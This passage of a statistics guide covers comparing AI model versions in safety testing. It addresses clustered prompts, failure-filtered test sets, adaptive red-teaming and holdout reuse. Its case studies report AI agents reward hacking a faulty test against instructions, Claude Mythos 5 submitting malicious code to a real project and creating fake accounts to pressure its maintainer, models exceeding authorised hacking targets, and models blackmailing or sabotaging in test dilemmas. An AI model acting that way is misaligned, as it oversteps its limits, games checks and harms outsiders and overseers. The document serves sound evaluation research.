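If each split tests a different slice, the merged p-value tests only the null hypothesis that none of them changed. Cheng and colleagues similarly object that intervals from repeated splits describe an average over splits, not the effect in any one subgroup. *P-values for high-dimensional regression* avoids this problem by merging p-values separately for each candidate. In every split, a candidate that the search didn't select gets a p-value of 1, and the p-values of the others are multiplied by the number selected. A slice can therefore pass the median rule only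 if at least half of the splits select it. In the earlier example with a true 7-point increase on medical prompts, the search picked "medical" in only about 30% of cases, so this rule would usually miss the increase. Letting each split select its top five slices would help, but their p-values would then be multiplied by five.

Liu, Yu and Li (2022), in *Multiple-Splitting Projection Test for High-Dimensional Mean Vectors*, get more power by estimating how strongly the splits agree. Each split learns a direction on one part of the data and tests it on the other. They convert the m p-values into z-scores and average them. If every pair of z-scores has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

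(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

The method estimates ρ, the correlation between the z-scores, from their spread, since similar results imply a high correlation. It then sets the cut-off for the least favorable value of ρ. The recommended number of splits is 30 to 60. The method tests the global null hypothesis and assumes that the z-scores are jointly normal.

In simulations by Liu and colleagues with 40 observations and 1,000 features, this test had more power than a single split and kept its error rate slightly below 5%. The median and average rules were so strict that they almost never gave a false alarm but had less power than a single split. Liu and colleagues also compared bone density in two parts of the skull in 29 mice, after artificially shrinking the difference to 18% of its original size. A single split gave a p-value of 0.25, while the repeated splits still rejected the null hypothesis.

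### How much power each approach has

Wang compared several tests on simulated normal data with 300 uncorrelated features and 40 observations per group. Some of the tests received a list of five features in advance. The table shows how often each test detected a difference at the 0.05 level.

| Test | One listed feature changed | One unlisted feature changed | All unlisted features changed slightly |
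|---|---|---|---|
| Direction for the five listed features, learned on half, tested on half | 55% | 5% | 5% |
| Random integration: the same direction plus a sum over all features | 50% | 6% | 12% |
| Hotelling's test of the five, all data | 83% | 5% | 5% |
| Bonferroni over all 300, all data | 48% | 49% | 12% |
| Kim and Ramdas's one-direction test | 7% | 7% | 47% |
| Sum over all 300, all data | 9% | 9% | 73% |

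The total difference, on a squared scale, was four times as large in the last column as in the others. Learning a direction on half of the data did much worse than testing the five features jointly on all of it. The Bonferroni correction did nearly as well as the learned direction without using a list, and it did equally well wherever the changed feature was. These results favor a simple correction over a learned direction when an evaluator expects a large change in one slice. An evaluator who expects many small changes needs a test that adds them up, but such a test can't identify a particular slice.

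Wang also tried a test that uses all the data for learning, but it still detected less than simpler tests. It learns a direction for each pair of observations from all the others and computes its p-value by repeating the whole procedure on simulated null data. With 60 features, it detected a change in one feature 32% of the time, compared with 66% for a test based on the largest difference. On gene data from leukemia patients, with sign flips in place of simulated data, the learned test found none of the three expected differences between two types of the disease, while a simple sum of squares found all three in both groups of patients.

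An evaluator who doesn't know what kind of change to expect can run several tests and compare the best result with the best results from running the same tests on null data. In another of Wang's simulations, the best single test for each case had 85% power when one listed feature changed and 75% when all the unlisted features changed, but no single test did well in both cases. A menu of four simple tests had 78% and 66% power in those cases. The menu's p-value accounts for the choice among the tests, but which test won is only descriptive. These figures come from small samples of continuous data, so the ranking may differ for rare yes-or-no failures.

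### Asking the models again

Evaluators can run both models again after finding an interesting subgroup, while clinical researchers can't easily repeat a trial. After the search picks "medical", the evaluator could collect ten new responses from each version to each of the 100 medical prompts. Rauba and colleagues collect fresh responses this way for their test of a single prompt.

Generating fresh responses removes only part of the selection noise. The medical slice may have been selected because the versions happened to give unrepresentative responses, or because the sample happened to include medical prompts that New handles worse. The second run removes the first source of noise but keeps the second because it reuses the same prompts.

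Suppose that New is better on some medical prompts and worse on others, with no difference on average, and that prompts and responses contribute equally to the variance. About 3.5 points of the 7-point gap selected in the search would remain in new responses to the same prompts. With ten responses per prompt, the standard error for these 100 prompts would be about 0.7 points, so the p-value would typically be below one in a million. The result would be correct for these prompts but would not generalize to new medical prompts, where the true difference is zero. If the versions were identical, we would expect none of the gap to remain.

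New prompts from the same source as the originals remove both kinds of noise, so an ordinary test needs no correction for the search. They can also require fewer responses. Running both versions once on 500 new medical prompts takes 1,000 responses, while collecting ten responses from each version to the 100 old prompts takes 2,000.

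## What if the prompts are related to one another?

The formulas so far treat each prompt as a separate draw from a large population. In the running example, the evaluator wrote 100 templates and filled in each one 20 times. If New handles a template badly, it will probably fail on many of its 20 prompts, so those prompts carry less information than 20 unrelated ones. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. Ignoring clusters makes standard errors too small. It also undermines sample splitting, because prompts from the same template end up in both halves.

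### How results become related

Prompts can be related because they entered the test set together:

- A template produces rewordings that differ in only a few words.
- An evaluator translates one question into several languages.
- Several questions concern the same passage or scenario.

The model may still answer each of these 20 prompts in a fresh session, so that no response affects another. But if the evaluator had drawn a different template, all 20 would have been different.

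In other cases, one response affects another. A model that refuses in the first turn of a conversation faces a different second turn from a model that complies. Agents that work together can copy one another. Calls sent to a company's servers in the same hour may be affected by the same temporary fault.

Repeated responses to one prompt also form a cluster. Miller averages the responses to each question before calculating a standard error. In his example, where the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, a second response to each question reduces the variance by a third, and an unlimited number of responses would reduce it by two thirds.

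A judge's mistakes can make scores correlated across prompts from different templates. If the judge scores every answer that names a poison as unsafe, even a warning, it will repeat that mistake wherever New gives such a warning. Clustering by template doesn't account for this, and adding more prompts doesn't average it out. The evaluator has to find such errors by reading a sample of the scored responses.

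### What clusters do to the standard error

Anthropic recommends clustering on the unit of randomization, meaning whatever the evaluator drew at random. In the running example, this is the template. For a paired comparison, Miller's clustered standard error is

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c [ Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) ]² )

where d_ic is the score difference on prompt i of template c, and d̄ is the average over all n prompts. For each template, the evaluator adds up the deviations from the average and squares the total. Unrelated deviations mostly cancel within a template, while deviations in the same direction produce a large total.

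If every cluster has m prompts and any two differences in a cluster have correlation r, clustering multiplies the variance by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × r

With 20 prompts per template and r = 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, so the 2,000 prompts carry about as much information as 300 unrelated ones. The standard error of the overall difference rises from 0.52 to about 1.4 points, and the p-value rises from 0.004 to about 0.27.

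Here is one set of results that would produce this correlation. New alone failed on 11 prompts in each of five templates, and Old alone failed on 10 prompts in a sixth. The other 45 disagreements, 15 failures by New and 30 by Old, were each in a different template. The totals are still 70 and 40, but without the first five templates Old would look worse than New. Another draw of 100 templates could easily have included two like those five, or eight.

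The correlation r is between score differences, not between failures. If both versions fail equally often on a hard template, their failures cluster but their score differences don't. The correlation is zero if the update changed nothing and positive if it affected some templates more than others.

Miller measured the effect of clustering on three evaluations using Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM includes translations of each school math problem.

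| Evaluation | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Given the average cluster sizes, these ratios imply correlations of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore not extreme, though these figures are for the scores of single models. Score differences between two versions may be less correlated, because pairing removes the difficulty that both versions share.

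Writing more prompts per template soon adds little information. With 100 templates and r = 0.3, five prompts per template give as much information as 227 unrelated prompts, and 20 per template (2,000 in total) give as much as 299. Adding more prompts from those templates could never give as much as 334. Spreading the 2,000 prompts over 500 templates instead would give as much information as about 1,050 unrelated prompts.

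### Why a random split by prompt fails

Suppose the 100 medical prompts come from five templates, and 8 of the 9 prompts on which only New failed come from a single template about drug doses. A random split by prompt puts about four of these eight failures in each half. The evaluator finds a medical problem in the first half and seems to confirm it in the second, but both results reflect the same chance draw of a template that New handles badly.

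If the evaluator splits by whole template, all eight failures end up in the same half. The other half then contains at most one medical prompt on which only New failed, so the pattern doesn't replicate.

The size of the problem follows from the bell curve. Suppose New and Old fail equally often on all 40 slices in the population, but the difference varies between templates, with r = 0.3. The evaluator picks the slice with the largest z-score in one half and runs a one-sided 5% test on it in the other. If the slices are independent and each contains many templates, the false alarm rates are:

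| | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|
| **Split by prompt** | 90% | 56% |
| **Split by template** | 26% | 5% |

When the data are split by prompt, a slice's results in the two halves have a correlation of 0.81, so the slice that looks worst in one half tends to look bad in the other. A clustered standard error doesn't fix this, because it is correct only for a slice chosen without looking at data from the same templates. Splitting by template makes the halves independent, as the proof for a held-out split requires, but the test on the second half still needs a clustered standard error.

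Cross-fitting has the same weakness. If prompts from the same template appear in every fold, a direction learned on four folds will fit the peculiarities of the templates in the fifth. The evaluator should therefore put all prompts from a template in the same fold.

This repair works if there are many independent templates. If two templates are near copies, the evaluator should treat them as one cluster. The problem is harder if the evaluator fills every template with the same 20 dangerous chemicals, because each chemical then appears in every fold. To keep both templates and chemicals separate, the evaluator could search for failure slices in prompts that combine half of the templates with half of the chemicals, then test those slices on prompts that combine the other halves. This leaves half of the prompts unused.

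### One observation per patient

The lupus study by Zhang and colleagues started with 1.2 million cells. Cells from the same person share that person's genes, illness and treatment, so the researchers tested one combined observation for each of the 261 people. They also adjusted for the batch in which each sample was processed, because people in the same batch may resemble one another for technical reasons, and combining cells wouldn't remove that resemblance.

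An evaluator can do the same by summing the vectors d_i g_i over the 20 prompts of each template, which leaves 100 vectors instead of 2,000. The ordinary standard error of these totals is practically the same as the clustered one. If the templates differ in size, summing weights every prompt equally, while averaging within templates weights every template equally. The two methods then estimate different quantities, so the evaluator should choose between them before seeing the results.

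The proofs by Zhang and colleagues assume independent observations from a common distribution. If the templates are independent draws, the proofs should also apply to template totals, but the sample size is then the number of templates. With five folds, the evaluator learns each direction from 80 templates instead of 1,600 prompts. The one-step correction was already doubtful with 40 tags and 1,600 prompts, and is more doubtful with 80 templates. The plug-in test's direction is also less likely to stabilize.

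The simulations in the paper also use independent observations, so they don't show how quickly the error rate rises when an evaluator ignores clusters. The lupus analysis used small folds of about 16 patients and 10 healthy people each. But nobody knows the true differences in real data, so we can't use the lupus results to measure the test's error rate.

### An audit with 5,400 calls and 36 names

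In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked whether a fairness audit of a language model still holds a year later. Playing an investor, the model received a startup pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same, but the founder's name and university varied. The 36 names signalled gender and one of six origins, and each appeared with elite and non-elite universities in three countries. Repeating each profile 25 times made 5,400 calls. Facchini sent the same prompts to GPT-4.1, under the same version identifier, in September 2025 and September 2026.

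The audit measured nine effects, such as how much more the model invested in founders with French names than in those with White American names. Four of the nine changed significantly when the calls are treated as independent, but none did when names are treated as the unit of analysis. The table shows those four changes, measured in standard deviations, with p-values after Holm's correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's.

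| Effect | Change over the year | p-value, by call | p-value, by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| French names | −0.30 | <0.001 | 0.131 |
| Elite university | −0.10 | 0.029 | 0.585 |
| Chinese rather than US university | +0.15 | 0.006 | 0.312 |
| British rather than US university | +0.11 | 0.049 | 0.609 |

The result for French names depends on six French and six White American names, no matter how many times the model is called. The case for clustering by name is weaker for the university effects, because every name appears with every kind of university and so a name's general appeal cancels out. Facchini calls the name-level analysis conservative for these effects and necessary for gender and origin.

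A joint test of all nine effects, with names as the unit of analysis, gave a p-value of 0.005. Like a test of the global null, it is evidence only that something changed. This p-value is also less reliable than the other p-values because it depends on a large-sample approximation for nine effects with only 36 names.

A run can also be a cluster, which matters because a comparison between two dates has only one run on each. Facchini repeated the test five weeks after the second run and found no detectable change in GPT-4.1, which makes ordinary variation between runs a less likely explanation for the change over the year. But in the same five weeks, the elite-university effect in a Claude model rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, which was significant even when analyzed by name. During the later Claude run, the first 5 repeats took 48 minutes and the other 20 took 18 minutes, so serving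 conditions may have changed partway through. Evaluators who compare Old and New can reduce this problem by mixing calls to the two versions in random order.

### Agents that copy one another

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied networks of 256 AI agents. All the agents in a network worked on the same programming problem, which had a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Their instructions forbade cheating to pass it. In each round, every agent saw the code six neighbors had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that stayed honest, and let the other 191 act freely.

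Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. One early cheat can therefore influence many later results. If the average correlation between pairs of agents in a network were only 0.05, the design effect for 191 agents would be 10.5, so they would provide about as much information as 18 independent agents.

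The experiment produced 9,167 results from only 12 networks. In one comparison, Vaid reshuffled the links in some networks so that an agent's neighbors seldom saw one another's work. Cheating reached 34% of agents in these networks and 26% in the others. Judging by the reported counts, these figures come from two networks of each kind, with about 380 agents per kind. A test that treated the agents as independent would give a p-value of about 0.015. But there are only six ways to choose two networks out of four, so a test that shuffles whole networks can't give a one-sided p-value below 1/6. Vaid acknowledges that the design had little power for this comparison.

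The programming problem also matters. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 results involved cheating. The sample size for a claim about new problems is therefore two, however many networks worked on each problem.

Most of Vaid's other experiments avoid contagion by showing each agent a prepared record instead of live teammates' work. A typical condition had 84 agents, six on each of 14 problems, and Vaid compared conditions within problems. The agents couldn't influence one another, but a claim about new problems is still based on only 14 problems.

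Copying can also multiply a judge's mistakes. In the first experiment, 22% of the submissions that an automatic detector flagged were not cheats. The detector follows fixed rules, so if agents copied an honest but unusual solution, it could flag every copy. Vaid revised the detector and had language models read every flagged submission with its experimental condition hidden. In the next six experiments, at least 99.4% of flagged submissions were cheats.

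An evaluator comparing Old and New in such a setting would run many separate networks with each version and give each network one score, such as its share of cheaters. Adding networks helps much more than making them larger.

### What a claim about fixed prompts escapes

If an evaluator claims only that New fails more often on these 2,000 prompts, the prompts don't have to be a random sample or unrelated to one another. It is enough that the responses are independent and that nobody used them to choose the prompts. The ordinary standard error then needs no correction for clusters. In the example where five templates account for most of New's extra failures, the p-value of 0.004 is still good evidence for this narrower claim.

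The claim doesn't extend to a new template, and Facchini's call-level results have the same limitation. They show that the model treats these 36 names differently from a year ago, which matters to a regulator who wants to know whether the old audit still applies. They are much weaker evidence about French founders in general.

Treating the prompts as fixed doesn't remove the dependence between responses that affect one another. For agents in a network, the unit of analysis is the whole network, even when the claim is about one fixed problem. An evaluator can give a whole conversation one score, for example by marking it unsafe if any turn is unsafe. When calls share a server fault, the unit is the session.

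### When there are few clusters

With few clusters, the clustered standard error is unreliable and tends to be too small. If the clusters are equal in size and their averages are roughly normal, the evaluator can correct this by multiplying Miller's standard error by √(G/(G − 1)), where G is the number of clusters, and taking the cut-off from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. The table shows how often a two-sided 5% test gives a false alarm without this correction, and the cut-off to use with it.

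| Clusters | False alarms without the repair | Cut-off with the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.4% | 1.98 |
| 25 | 6.7% | 2.06 |
| 11 | 9.1% | 2.23 |
| 5 | 15% | 2.78 |

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that these scenarios belong to 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs (confidence interval 1.2% to 7.8%).

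With five runs in each of 25 scenarios, a model would score 4% whether it cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the others, or once in each of five scenarios. For a claim about new scenarios, though, the standard error is 4.0 points in the first case and 1.6 in the second. If scenarios in the same environment resemble one another, the clusters are the 11 environments rather than the scenarios.

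When there are few clusters, an evaluator can test a difference by randomly swapping the labels "Old" and "New" for whole scenarios. Only scenarios where the versions differ affect the result. If there are k of them, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ᵏ, so at least six must differ before the p-value can fall below 0.05. The test can't separate GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%, which could be a single cheating run) from GPT-6.2 Sol (1.1%) because there was so little cheating. The gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8% and Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% is large enough to be significant with scenarios as the unit, whichever scenarios it came from.

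Facchini used a related method, the wild cluster bootstrap, for the name-level p-values:

1. Fit the statistical model with the effect of interest set to zero, and record how far each result lies from its prediction.
2. Toss a coin for each name, and reverse the sign of all that name's deviations if it lands heads.
3. Add the deviations back to the predictions, estimate the effect again and divide it by its clustered standard error.
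4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 1,999 times, and count how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one.

Because all of a name's deviations change sign together, the simulated data keep the similarity between results for the same name.

An evaluator can also adapt the test that reruns the whole search by swapping the labels for all of a template's prompts together. With 100 templates there are plenty of possible swaps, but an average difference of zero no longer ensures the symmetry that the test requires. If nine templates in ten became 2 points safer and the tenth became 18 points less safe, the average difference would be zero but the distribution would be lopsided, so the false alarm rate could differ from 5%.

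In the medical slice, five templates allow only 32 combinations of labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625. This test therefore can't reach the 0.05 level even if New is worse on every medical template. More prompts from the same five templates wouldn't lower that minimum, but a sixth medical template would lower it to 0.031.

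## What if the set was built or reused because of a model's failures?

The tests described so far start from prompts that the evaluator wrote or drew without knowing how either version would respond. Many safety sets instead contain prompts chosen because of how a model responded. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, save the prompts that worked, and developers collect conversations that users complained about. If evaluators check whether an update helped by comparing New with Old's original scores on a set of Old's failures, the comparison will favor New even when nothing has changed.

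### A filter that every prompt has passed

Suppose an evaluator runs Old once on each of 10,000 candidate prompts and keeps those on which it fails. Suppose also that Old's failure probability p varies across prompts according to a Beta(1,4) distribution, which has a mean of 20%. Most prompts are then fairly safe, and about 6% have a failure probability above one half. The evaluator keeps roughly 2,000 prompts.

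A prompt with failure probability p passes with probability p, so the filter favors the worst prompts. The average failure probability among those it keeps is

(average of p²) / (average of p) = (1/15) / (1/5) = 1/3

Old's recorded failure rate on the set is 100% because the evaluator threw out every prompt that Old handled safely. A second run of Old would fail on only 33% of the prompts, and so would New if it were an exact copy of Old. An evaluator who compared that copy's results with Old's recorded ones would find an apparent improvement of 67 points, which is 63 standard errors from zero.

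This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be less extreme the next time. It also affects tests on people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an experiment that gave people a second try at reasoning questions they had got wrong, to separate consistent errors from random ones. Their first and second answers agreed only moderately.

Splitting the set doesn't help. If the evaluator searches 1,000 of the prompts for slices and tests those slices on the other 1,000, Old's recorded failure rate is 100% in both halves and New's is about 33%, so any large slice seems to replicate. This happens even if the two halves are independent, because Old's recorded response is no longer a random draw from its possible responses, since a safe one would have kept the prompt out of the set. Cross-fitting and label shuffling fail for the same reason. Old and New disagree on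 about 1,333 prompts, and New's response is the safe one on all of them.

The size of the artefact depends on how much the prompts differ. If Old had a 20% chance of failing on each prompt, a second run would fail on 20% of the set. If each prompt either always or never caused a failure, the second run would fail on the whole set and there would be no artefact. Stricter filters shrink the artefact slowly. When the evaluator keeps only prompts on which Old failed k times out of k, the next run fails on (k + 1)/(k + 5) of them. That is half for three runs and 73% for ten, and only one candidate prompt in 35 passes even the three-run filter.

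The artefact can also make New look worse. If users report New's failures after its release and the developer then tries the same prompts on Old, Old will look safer even if the two models are identical.

### Running Old again

The evaluator can remove this artefact by discarding the scores used for filtering and running Old again on the kept prompts, alongside New. Two identical versions then both fail on about 33% of the prompts, and a paired test has its usual error rate. Filtering again would bring the artefact back, because dropping the prompts that Old handles safely on the rerun returns its recorded failure rate to 100%, while a third run would fail on 43%.

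The rerun also has to let Old's responses vary. With random sampling switched off, Old may repeat its recorded failures. A trivial update can change the wording of New's answers enough to turn many of those failures into safe responses, so much of the 67-point gap could remain after the rerun. Sampling several responses at the normal setting, or slightly rewording the prompts for both versions, lets Old's responses vary too.

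Even with a good rerun, the set still overrepresents prompts that Old tends to fail on. Suppose New also fails on 20% of all candidate prompts, but its failures are unrelated to Old's. On the kept set, New fails on 20% of prompts and Old fails on 33%. The table shows the measured change in failure rate, in percentage points, for three possible updates.

| New | Against Old's recorded scores | Against a rerun of Old | On newly drawn prompts |
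|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of Old | −67 | 0 | 0 |
| As unsafe as Old overall, with unrelated weaknesses | −80 | −13 | 0 |
| 5 points less safe overall, with unrelated weaknesses | −75 | −8 | +5 |

A lower failure rate for New than for Old's rerun supports the claim that New fails less often on this set of prompts, which Old used to fail. If Old is no longer available, New's failure rate on the set is still valid, but the evaluator can't say how much of the drop from 100% came from the update. To show that New is safer in general, the evaluator needs prompts chosen without regard to how Old responded. The last row of the table shows how misleading the set can be. Successive versions usually share many weaknesses, though, and if their failure probabilities had a correlation of 0.5, the 13-point gap in the second row would shrink to 7.

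The recorded scores remain usable if the filter treats both versions alike. In the running example, an evaluator could drop the 1,810 prompts on which both versions were safe. The remaining 190 include the same 70 failures by New alone and 40 by Old alone, so the z-score barely changes, from 2.87 to 2.92. But the difference in failure rates grows from 1.5 to 16 percentage points, and it describes only prompts on which at least one version had already failed.

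### Exams made of hard questions

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. They accepted a seed question only if at least one of five named models got it wrong at least once in four runs, then built a family of four related questions from each seed they used. This filter is lenient, since a question that each of the five models gets wrong 2% of the time has a one-in-three chance of passing. With a single model and the Beta(1,4) distribution, requiring at least one failure in four runs would keep half of the candidates. The recorded failure rate would be 40% and the rate in new runs 29%, so the artefact would be 11 points instead of 67.

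At most one question in each family is the seed, so most of the published scores can't come from the runs the filter used. The exam therefore largely avoids the crude artefact, and its five best models answer 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A model from the original five is still at some disadvantage against its successor, because the exam contains questions like those it got wrong. This bias is probably small, since a failure by any one of the original five could add a question. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is now running a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for people who find tasks that leading models still fail.

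*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used a much harsher filter for its expert questions. The organizers rejected any question that a leading model answered correctly, and the University of Sydney (2026) attributes the low first scores to this filter. According to The Decoder's *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"*, the organizers tried 70,000 questions on the models, and 13,000 were too difficult.

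Such a filter also keeps questions with errors in the answer key, because a correct answer can't match a wrong key. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from the exam, 16 of which had an incorrect or unphysical reference answer. If 3% of the 70,000 submissions had a wrong key and all of those passed the filter, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 that remained, before any human review. A safety filter keeps a judge's mistakes in the same way. Suppose Old is truly unsafe on 5% of prompts, and the judge flags all of those responses but also 2% of the safe ones. Then 28% of the kept prompts are false alarms, and many of them will seem fixed when New words its answer differently.

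### How OpenAI's system cards handle it

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI describes its Production Benchmarks as multi-turn conversations that are representative of production data but deliberately more challenging. It warns that scores will be lower than on its standard set. In this description, OpenAI does not explain how it found the challenging conversations. If staff picked those on which an earlier model had failed, that model's score is a fair baseline only if they ran it on them again. Even then, the earlier turns of a saved conversation would stay the same, and they may contain replies that the newer model would never have given.

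The GPT-4.5 system card describes a safer design. For each category of toxic content, OpenAI took the 200 public conversations in which the user's last message had the highest toxicity scores. Neither tested model's response to that message affects which conversations are chosen, so scores on these conversations need no correction for regression to the mean.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests drawn from production and human red-teaming. The strength of this evidence depends partly on which model the red-teamers were attacking when they wrote the requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers cases flagged by users. People flag a conversation because of a particular response, so the model that gave it has already failed on that case before the comparison begins. When OpenAI (2026) updated some of the card's alignment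 evaluations later that month, it added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions, so later models can be compared with it on the same tests.

### Replaying an incident

Sometimes a whole test is built because of a single failure. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the exercise's scope in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

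In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this run with simulated tools. They stopped the transcript just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, summarised its work, and let seven models continue from there. Mythos 5 attacked in every run, even after the researchers added 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. All of the other six models except Claude Opus 5.5 also attacked frequently.

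The researchers reran Mythos 5, so its baseline is sound. But the replay starts from a point Mythos 5 had reached by its own choices, and every other model inherits its plan. The researchers also wrote 100 new hacking scenarios in which each model had to get that far by itself. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had both attacked often in the replay, so using the replay alone would have badly overstated how often they start such an attack.

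The drop from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 is far too large to be due to chance. Järviniemi and colleagues still decline to call it an improvement in alignment, because the newer Claude models recognised the scenarios as alignment tests much more often.

OpenAI built a similar evaluation after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In AISI's scenarios the order is reversed, with Sol at 7% and Astra at 32%. The two evaluations measure somewhat different behaviour, and in 89% of AISI's runs Astra stated in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on real systems. Still, someone who had seen only one of these results would probably have predicted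 the other wrongly. Each set of scenarios came from a particular failure, so neither p-value would extend to hacking tasks in general.

### Red-teamers who adapt

A skilled red-teamer reads each response and changes the next prompt accordingly. Suppose every attempt on Old has a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is then 64%, and the red-teamer saves the prompt that worked. That prompt works only 5% of the time when sent to Old again. Replaying saved attacks will therefore make almost any new model look robust.

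A fairer comparison gives the red-teamers the same number of attempts against each version and scores each session as a whole, for example by whether any attempt succeeded. Someone who practises on Old for a week gets better at attacking before they try New, so the evaluator should assign versions to sessions at random and hide which is which.

AISI's 100 scenarios have much of this structure. The comparison is paired by scenario, but a separate model, Claude Opus 5, ran every scenario and reacted to what the tested model did, so no two models faced exactly the same sequence of inputs.

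Adaptive collection also allows an exact test if the red-teamer sends each prompt to both versions, in a fresh conversation, before choosing the next one. If the versions are identical, each disagreement is equally likely to be either version's failure, whatever happened before. The evaluator can decide in advance to stop after 100 disagreements and count how many were New's failures. For identical versions, a count of 59 or more has a 4.4% probability. Stopping whenever New is far enough behind would invalidate the test. So would stopping after a fixed number of prompts and treating the number of disagreements as fixed, because the red-teamer could preserve New's deficit by switching to harmless prompts.

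A rejection shows that the versions differ on some of the kinds of inputs the red-teamer explored. It doesn't show that New is worse overall, since the red-teamer may have found one of New's weaknesses and kept testing it.

### One set, many releases

Developers also reuse the same set across releases. The system cards for GPT-4.5 and for o3 and o4-mini both list a "challenging" refusal set with the same description, and in the latter OpenAI notes that recent models already do very well on the standard set. Reuse can cause problems only when developers act on the results, which is why they run the tests.

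Suppose a developer trains 20 candidates that are all exactly as safe as Old, and releases the one with the lowest failure rate on the 2,000 prompts. If the versions disagree about as often as in the running example, the winner will look roughly 0.7 points safer than it is. A one-sided 5% test against Old on the same scores will show a significant improvement about a third of the time. The next release then starts from this winner and its understated failure rate.

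*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a reusable holdout, a sealed dataset that an analyst can consult many times through a program called Thresholdout. Applied to safety prompts, it would work like this:

1. The developer computes a failure rate on an open development set.
2. Thresholdout compares it with the rate on the sealed set. If the two differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added to the comparison, it returns the development figure, and the developer learns almost nothing about the sealed prompts.
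3. If they differ by more, it returns the sealed figure with noise added and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The guarantee comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any single sealed prompt can influence the answers. For a budget B, a noise level σ and n sealed prompts, replacing one prompt changes the probability of any sequence of answers by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε = 2B/(σn). With 2,000 prompts, noise of 1 percentage point and a budget of 10, ε is 1 and the factor is 2.7. This protection is weak, and the noise is already two thirds of the 1.5-point difference between Old and New, so the method suits much larger sets or effects. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) says that the number of bad hypotheses the reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size, and offers an alternative that accepts a wider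 range of hypotheses.

Keeping prompts secret is a simpler precaution. Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of their exam, which makes it harder to train on the other questions. But a developer who sees a score for every candidate model can still use those scores to choose among them.

### Training towards the test

Selection among a few candidates can exploit only the noise in the scores, but training on material that resembles the test can affect the scores much more. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their test places Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which the assistant behaved well.

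Training on about 10,000 ordinary transcripts of this kind cut the misbehaviour rate from 22% to 15%. Using transcripts in which the assistant reasoned more about its values cut it to 3%, and using nearly three times as much of that data cut it to about 1%. But this direct training did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Anthropic also trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on such dilemmas. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from that training.

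A p-value for the drop from 22% to 1% could be valid. The trained model does behave better in these dilemmas, and rerunning the old model would confirm it. New dilemmas from the same generator probably would too, because the training scenarios had the same structure as the test. The gap appeared only when the researchers used a different kind of test.

Other training did carry over. Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. With 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations, they matched the result of 85 million tokens of direct training, and the model also did better on an older version of the broad audit. How much a score on the dilemmas indicated about a model's broader behavior therefore depended on what its developers had trained it on.

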